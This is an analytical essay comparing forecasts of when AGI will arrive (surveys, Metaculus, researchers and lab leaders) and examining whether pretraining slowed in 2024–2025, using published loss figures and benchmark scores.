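Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus and revise it at any time. On July 26, 2026, its list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 23, 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general" AI system, with about 1,900.

Both questions use fixed lists of tests. The tests for weakly general AI require only software, while general AI must also be able to assemble a model car. A forecaster who expects language models to improve quickly and robots slowly will therefore give very different dates for the two, and neither date is quite a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

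Metaculus's date for general AI is about 18 years earlier than the median expert's date for AGI. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, and someone who expects nothing to happen until 2070 has little reason to keep updating a forecast. This selection effect is probably stronger than in AI Impacts' surveys, where the organisers choose whom to invite. But Metaculus forecasters can respond to news the day it appears, while AI Impacts took more than 18 months to publish its latest answers.

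### Whether present methods are enough

Critics describe a belief that AGI will arrive soon and that scaling will produce it. These surveys mostly cover the date, but a small poll from October 2026 also covered the method. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

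Of these respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. That is far more than AI Impacts' results would suggest, though this poll used a definition that was easier to meet and came almost two years later.

On method, 52.4% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Only 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be.

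These figures show that some researchers hold one belief without the other. Of the 103 researchers, 54 thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, and 35 neither expected AGI within five years nor thought it already existed. Even if all 35 were among the 54, at least 19 researchers thought AGI needed a breakthrough and also expected it soon or thought it had arrived. Like Hassabis, they appear to expect the discovery to come quickly.

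The poll is too small to give precise percentages for the profession, and researchers who volunteer for a news site's poll may differ from those who don't. But the minimum of 19 describes only the people polled, so it holds even if they aren't representative. Nearly a fifth of them gave a near date for AGI that scaling alone couldn't explain.

### Do people with nearer dates worry more?

The best case for a connection comes from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in that field surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Both the nearness of the date and the level of worry far exceed what AI Impacts found among researchers in general.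 (The risk advocates' dates have probably moved nearer since then. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that some of the best-known had begun to speak of 2027.)

But people who attend such a summit are already more worried about AI than most, and very likely expect AGI sooner too. The survey therefore shows that people who organise their work around AI risk tend to expect AGI fairly soon, but not that expecting it sooner makes anyone more worried.

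In AI Impacts' surveys, HLMI forecasts and risk estimates have moved together only some of the time. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. By 2024 the date had moved only another five years closer, yet the median risk on the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The average in 2024 was higher than the median, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

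The Forecasting Research Institute's groups show the opposite pattern, with earlier forecasts accompanying more optimism. Superforecasters gave the earliest date for eight-hour tasks, and 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public gave the latest date, and only 42.0% expected a positive effect. Experts were in between on both. The question about AI's effect covers jobs, schools and relationships as well as catastrophe, so a person could be pessimistic without fearing extinction. The results are still some evidence against the view that fear of AI comes mainly from believing it will arrive soon.

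According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed".

In the rival survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with 51% giving AI Impacts a figure of 10% or more, because someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still be more troubled by deepfakes. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information. Optimism and worry also overlap. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and about half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

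The closest thing to a sample of accelerationists comes from the 2024 survey, in which AI Impacts asked AI researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 29% chose the present pace and 34% chose a slower one. Few of those who favored a faster pace are likely to have read Verdon's thermodynamic argument for acceleration.

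If the critics are right, researchers who want AI to progress faster and those who want it to slow down should predict similar dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and both groups' dates should be earlier than those of researchers content with the present pace. AI Impacts has published anonymised answers from its 2023 survey, which asked about both pace and HLMI, so a test of the claim could start there.

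## How the forecasts have moved and how expired ones turned out

When someone forecasts AGI in 2027, that year may be their median, the single year they think most likely, or only a year that they think nothing rules out. The table lists the main dates and marks which of these each one is. The dates for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which traces their medians for AGI back several years, and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

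| Speaker | Group | Stated | Milestone | Forecast date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Risk | 1999 | Self-improving AI beyond human level | 2020 | Most likely |
| Cotra | Risk | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 | Median |
| Cotra | Risk | Aug 2022 | Transformative AI, lower bar | 2040 | Median |
| Lifland | Risk | Jul 2022 | AGI | 2050 | Median |
| Kokotajlo | Risk | Dec 2022 | AGI | 2027 | Median |
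| Lifland | Risk | Jan 2026 | AGI | Jan 2035 | Median |
| Kokotajlo | Risk | Jan 2026 | AGI | Dec 2030 | Median |
| Attendees of a risk summit | Risk | Feb 2026 | AGI | 2033 | Median |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | Risk | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | More likely than not |
| OpenAI | Lab | 2023 | Superintelligence | 2033 | Possibility |
| Amodei | Lab | Aug 2023 | Seems well educated in conversation | 2025 or 2026 | Possibility |
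| Musk | Lab | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | "Probably" |
| Altman | Lab | Sep 2024 | Superintelligence | 2030 to 2035 | Possibility |
| Amodei | Lab | Oct 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 | Earliest |
| Amodei | Lab | Jan 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans | 2026 or 2027 | Most likely |
| Hassabis | Lab | Jan 2025 | AGI | 2030 | Median |
| Altman | Lab | Dec 2025 | Superintelligence | 2035 | Almost certain by then |
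| Amodei | Lab | Jan 2026 | Powerful AI | Early 2028 | Possibility |
| Altman | Lab | Aug 2026 | Internal AGI | End of 2026 | Expected |
| Hassabis | Lab | Oct 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Not stated |
| Erdil | Accelerationist | Nov 2023 | AI for any remote job | About 2063 | Central estimate |
| Erdil | Accelerationist | 2025 | AI for any remote job | About 2055 | Central estimate |
| AI researchers | Survey | 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 50% date |
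| AI researchers | Survey | Dec 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | 50% date |
| Expert panel | Survey | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | Median, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Platform | Jul 2026 | Weakly general AI | Aug 2028 | Median |
| Metaculus | Platform | Jul 2026 | General AI | Oct 2032 | Median |

Guillaume Verdon declined to name a year when Lex Fridman asked, and Marc Andreessen gives none in his remarks on scaling, so neither man appears here.

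### A measure of movement

The speed at which a forecast is moving is the change in the predicted date divided by the time between the two forecasts.

movement = (new date − old date) / (time between forecasts)

Zero means that the forecast date didn't change. One means that the date slipped by a year for every year that passed, so AGI stayed equally far away. A negative number means that the date moved earlier.

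Ajeya Cotra moved her date from 2050 to 2040 in two years, a rate of −5 years per year. On Metaculus, the date for weakly general AI slipped 16 months, from April 2027 to August 2028, in about 11 months. That is a rate of roughly +1.5, so the milestone was further away at the end than at the start.

| Forecast | Change | Period | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2061 to 2042 | 2016 to 2024 | −2.4 |
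| Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 to 2040 | 2020 to 2022 | −5 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2050 to 2031 | Jul 2022 to Apr 2025 | −7 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 to 2027 | Dec 2022 to Jan 2025 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 to Dec 2030 | Jan 2025 to Jan 2026 | +3.5 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 to Jan 2035 | Apr 2025 to Jan 2026 | +4.7 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Apr 2027 to Aug 2028 | 11 months to Jul 2026 | +1.5 |
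| Kokotajlo and Lifland, automated coder | About 18 months earlier | Jan to Apr 2026 | −6 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecast dates later. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

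The measure exaggerates changes over short periods. A shift of 18 months in one quarter gives −6, which looks like a bigger change than Cotra's −5, even though her date moved by ten years.

The sharpest recent turn came in November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Twelve weeks later, Lifland and his colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median therefore moved at least a year earlier in less than three months, a movement of −4 or beyond in forecast years per calendar year.

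Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The team took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. He had been reassured that month because three forecasting methods agreed, but he now thinks the dates they agreed on were too late.

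Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complained that many forecasters were only making an update they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

### When the question changes

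Kokotajlo's median appears to have fallen by 20 years during 2020, from about 2050 to 2030, but some of that fall may only reflect a difference in what he was forecasting. AI Futures Project inferred the 2050 figure from his estimate of a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 figure was his 50% date for a "point of no return", which need not be the arrival of AGI.

Newspapers created movement in another way, by comparing different kinds of date. When the team published *AI 2027*, 2027 was their most likely single year and their medians were later. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030 because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. In January 2026, HotNews.ro, relaying The Guardian, gave 2034 as the team's new date for superintelligence. Anyone who compares that with the scenario's superintelligence in late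 2027 gets a movement of nearly +9. Kokotajlo's median for AGI slipped by about two and a half years over the same period, or about +3. (According to AI Futures Project, several newspapers had also mistaken Lifland's settings, which the model's website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's view.)

A change of wording can also hide how far a forecast has moved. OpenAI called superintelligence "conceivable" by 2033, and two and a half years later Sam Altman called it "almost certain" by 2035. Comparing only the dates gives a movement of +0.8, which suggests that superintelligence stayed almost as far away. But if "conceivable" meant a 10% chance and "almost certain" meant 90%, the median moved from well after 2033 to well before 2035, and could easily have come many years nearer. Dario Amodei's nearly constant dates also hide movement, because the milestone changed.

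The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This makes them easier to compare with one another but harder to score. If companies pause development in 2027, as the team wants them to, and no AI has become a superhuman researcher by the end of the year, that won't show the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasts that have fallen due

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast for 2020 was wrong. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk also said that AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026, which gives only an earliest date and so wouldn't be proved wrong if AGI came later. His vague announcement of superintelligence in November 2026 doesn't show whether he was right either.

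Less famous forecasters were more precise. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered a six-figure bet that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. HOC did not meet that goal. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. None did, but 60% forecasts should fail 40% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against him.

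In 2023, Amodei forecast that by 2025 or 2026 a model might seem generally well educated over an hour's conversation. That forecast has held up well, and most people who use current chatbots would probably agree. His much bolder forecast of "2026 or 2027" does not expire until the end of 2027.

Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research expects this to be proven clearly wrong by the middle of that year, but notes that Anthropic's confidence in the prediction is unclear, since only some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50%. If Anthropic meant 30%, a miss would hardly count against it. Redwood itself expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic, if correct, suggests that this was too cautious. Doubling the speed of engineering less than doubles the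 overall speed of research, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have AGI internally expires on December 31, 2026, and he will judge whether it came true. OpenAI reported, based on its own measurements, that it had met its September 2026 goal of an automated research intern. Altman said the company might fail completely at its later goal, an automated researcher by March 2028.

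So far, the forecasts of AGI precise enough to fail have failed. Those that survive mostly contain a "might" or an "as soon as".

### How AI 2027 compares with events

Kokotajlo's team included many numerical predictions in their AI 2027 scenario so that people could check it. They reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that progress on these measures in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

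The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. In the scenario, scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The leading company was three to nine months ahead in the scenario, but the team judged the real lead to be two months at most.

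The 65% is a rough figure. The team averaged across categories so that predictions about computing power, which made up seven of the 15, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. On time horizons, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the team's original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.

The team converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. The scenario's self-accelerating phase runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing those months by the pace, 0.65, gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

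By August 2026 the team put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an automated coder would then arrive in mid-2027. But the two grades don't cover the same predictions, because the team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly, and the late-2025 computing power forecasts, where it had mostly done well. The team counted public attention to AI as its biggest numerical error. The scenario also described China merging its AI companies' projects, which had not happened. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario, but that is only one measure, and it depends on METR's estimate.

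The team is grading its own work, and Scott Alexander, who praises Kokotajlo's 2021 story, isn't an independent judge either, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the story's misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022.

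Other forecasters' errors in 2025 also went in both directions. Respondents to one survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected AGI companies to earn about half as much revenue as they did. Readers can therefore conclude that progress is slower or faster than forecasters expected, depending on whether they look at the benchmark or at revenue.

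### Always twenty years away

People who distrust all such dates often cite *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made from the 1950s onwards. Of the 62 predictions it classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. If a field always puts AI 20 years away, its forecast date moves one year later every year, which is a movement of +1.

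They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a mistake in the comparison of experts with non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong reanalysed the data, predictions still clustered 10 to 25 years ahead, with 36% of them in that range. The share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. The reanalysis did not support the earlier claim that experts predict no differently from non-experts.

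The old pattern fits today's surveys better than it fits the public figures critics have in mind. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected high-level machine intelligence in about 17 years, and the 2026 expert panel expected AGI in 24 years. Kokotajlo, Amodei and Hassabis all name dates within a few years. Those dates may be wrong, but they can be checked much sooner. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that people who predicted AI in public gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, so the gap between today's public figures and survey respondents is not new.

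Armstrong and Sotala also warned that a date based on growing computing power is only as reliable as the argument that AI needs no new insight, and they found that forecasters often omitted it.

### Have the groups converged?

AI-risk forecasters' AGI dates have moved much closer to those of lab leaders since 2020, mostly because the risk forecasters changed theirs. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. The gap between their medians had shrunk from 31 years to 11 by January 2024, and to three by April 2025. In November 2026 their team put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their medians are therefore near the dates Amodei and Hassabis give, and Amodei's date has changed little since 2024.

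This agreement is not entirely independent. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. He then moved his median earlier five times in a row. He attributes the mid-2024 move at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. His later moves had more to do with models and test results.

Surveyed AI researchers have moved in the same direction, but their latest date is still more than a decade behind.

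There are too few dates from accelerationists to tell whether they have converged with anyone. Ege Erdil is the only accelerationist in the table with two forecasts of the same milestone, and they give a movement of between −4 and −8, depending on the month in 2025 when he made the second. That is about as fast as Cotra's date moved, but his latest date is still a quarter of a century after Hassabis's. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, whom journalists also call accelerationists, have said that AGI is already here, but we can't calculate a movement for either man without an earlier date.

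Erdil may also revise his date in response to different evidence than Lifland would, so a record benchmark score could move Lifland's date earlier without changing Erdil's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But a forecaster can expect fast gains and still give a late date if he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded.

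## The pretraining slowdown of 2024–2025: what was reported and measured

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger training runs were producing smaller gains than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had hoped for. These reports gave anyone whose predicted date for AGI depended on pretraining a reason to reconsider it. At the time, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining had stopped working. Some of those guesses can now be checked, because OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses in late 2026.

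### The reports of November 2024

The Information was the first to report doubts inside OpenAI about an unreleased model code-named Orion. Reuters and Bloomberg followed within days, according to Booth's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024). *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarises the reports, in which anonymous employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit* says some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was no better than its predecessor in certain areas, such as coding.

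Bloomberg's article, which TechCentral republished in full, covered three companies. Nearly all its claims about how well the models performed came from anonymous sources.

| Model | What unnamed people told Bloomberg | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Orion (OpenAI) | It missed the company's target, did badly on coding questions it hadn't trained on, and was a smaller step than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (two people) | Declined to comment |
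| The next Gemini (Google) | It fell short of internal expectations (three people) | "Pleased with the progress" |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | It beat the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost called for (one person) | Still planned to release it, but gave no date |

Anthropic had removed from its website the promise that 3.5 Opus would arrive "later this year", a change readers could check for themselves. The company called the removal a marketing decision, and a spokesperson told Booth that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws."

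The anonymous complaints and Anthropic's denial can both be true, because a model's loss can fall exactly as predicted while the model disappoints the people who paid for it. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, got the impression from conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic that people there had expected AI to be writing PhD theses by then.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which is generally taken to be the finished Orion, on February 27, 2025. OpenAI's chief system architect said in a talk, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, that the company had wanted another tenfold jump in scale but didn't have enough chips in one place, so it trained the model across several clusters. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o.

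Many people found it underwhelming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model that Anthropic already had on sale, and saw this as "a big disaster". (That is his guess about OpenAI's view, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.)

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The company had used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-numbered GPT as for the one before. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 had used six months earlier. This looked to many people like the end of scaling.

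"Scaling is over" could mean that the scaling law had stopped holding, that it still held but each gain was too expensive, that good training data was running short, or that the products had disappointed people. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

### Did the scaling law fail?

A scaling law predicts loss, so poor answers to coding questions can't refute it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team preferred loss to benchmarks as a measure of progress, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

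On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心.

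The larger model predicted better, so pretraining was still working. But the loss fell by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, less than half the 0.08 it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the employees who called Orion a smaller step were right by this measure.

It is harder to say whether the step was smaller than a scaling law predicts. GPT-4.5's loss was 3.7% below GPT-4's. Kaplan's 2020 formula predicts an 11% drop for ten times the compute, but he and his colleagues fitted it to web text and left out the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, GPT-4.5's loss above the floor would be 11% lower than GPT-4's. OpenAI admits it doesn't know the floor, according to Mint's *Explained*.

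OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, so an uncorrected graph would understate how much GPT-4.5 improved.

Another test uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, they differ mainly in scale rather than method. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and to predict the scores of a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded the prediction.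 This is decent evidence, though it assumes that Meta's trend applies to OpenAI's models and that OpenAI learned nothing else useful in the two years after GPT-4.

The claim that the law broke is based on a few anonymous remarks about disappointing performance, and measurements published since then give it little support, though none of this proves that the law held exactly.

### What each gain cost

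The claim about cost has much better support, because OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, just as it was finishing Orion. It used this method to make o1, previewed in September 2024, and o3, released the following April.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came only from later stages of training. The published losses for o1 and o3 are consistent with this claim. The table lists these losses beside scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 took both sets of figures from a post that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on December 4, 2026.

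| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, a substantial gain. But o1, released two months earlier, had gained 15.5 points with no improvement in pretraining. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

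In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reported that until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (all later training, including RL). With the new reasoning techniques, a developer could cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, pretraining costs fall from $200 million to $20 million while post-training costs stay at $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate because Epoch had little data and the saving depends on the benchmark.

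These savings apply only to training, since a reasoning model costs more to run.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. RL requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a bigger model. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more good tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI improved a smaller model as far as it could and released that.

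Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

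Chips were also scarce. If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations. Such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and probably more, You told Transformer. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. The company would have had to use around half of them for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

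OpenAI therefore never tested what 100 times GPT-4's compute could do. People judged GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's compute, against the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came with a roughly hundredfold increase.

The closest thing to a test of brute-force scaling was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. It had been pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. It scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, less than a point above o3. Some observers told Transformer that xAI lacked its competitors' better algorithms, which would mean that scale brought little benefit without them.

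### Did good data run out?

Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. OpenAI had tried to make up for missing text with text written by earlier models, and employees said this made Orion too much like them. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Booth that the shortage was worst in reasoning and mathematics, where there isn't much high-quality material.

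These accounts suggest a shortage of particular kinds of text. This is a weaker claim than saying the internet had run out of text, and it explains why RL helped so much in the same subjects, where a model can generate its own checked solutions.

The loss also kept falling, which a general shortage should have prevented. In November 2026 OpenAI's latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761 on the company's code, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732. At least for code, either the shortage was less severe than people feared or researchers could work around it. Code may be the easiest case, since a program can test model-written code before anyone trains on it. It is less clear that developers have found an equally good substitute for, say, careful historical writing.

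### Disappointing products

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a bad product launch being mistaken for a technical limit. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* calls the release botched and mentions complaints about the model's personality, but says the two reasoning versions were clearly the best models of their kind. People used OpenAI's models more after the release. But officials in Washington were quickly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and that AGI was no longer a worry.

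GPT-5's benchmark results were better than its public reception. In the table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 scores 150, about 24 points above the original GPT-4 and 3 above o3. The gain was small for anyone who already had o3, but over 20 points for the many people who had only used GPT-4o, provided they used the slower reasoning versions.

GPT-4.5's reception is less of a misunderstanding, because it scored 137.2 on this index, while o1, which OpenAI had already released, scored 142.3.

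### Progress after the reports

Progress on benchmarks sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before then, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Newspapers were therefore reporting a slowdown just as the main measures of ability were rising faster.

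Epoch links the change to reasoning models and RL. The dates match only loosely, since April was five months before the o1 preview, but a turning point estimated from so few models could easily be off by several months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more careful test that April, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

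The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in RL. It also included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

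*General capability* raises the more basic objection that equal steps on Epoch's index need not be equal steps in ability, just as the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 isn't quite the same as the gap between 115 and 130. The "90% faster" figure applies to the index and may not apply to AI in general.

The best score kept rising in 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. That is still about 15 points a year.

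Scores on individual benchmarks rose much faster. QbitAI reported that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98% for Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of small games with unexplained rules, the best model scored about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. OpenAI advertises 99.9% for Astra, but it got that score with software features it had designed. The foundation's like-for-like score of 62.7% is a better comparison with March, and is still a large improvement in six months.

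These scores can't show whether pretraining recovered, because they measure finished models. OpenAI credits pretraining, RL and alignment work together for Astra.

### Pretraining in 2026

The published losses are better evidence, and they show that pretraining recovered. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5, pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The loss then began to fall quickly, and METR estimated that it has fallen about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Anthropic's loss also fell faster over time, from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November.

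The two companies use different data, so Anthropic's 0.225 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.732. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of how the company measures loss, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. But a quirk of that sample wouldn't explain why Anthropic's curve has a similar shape.

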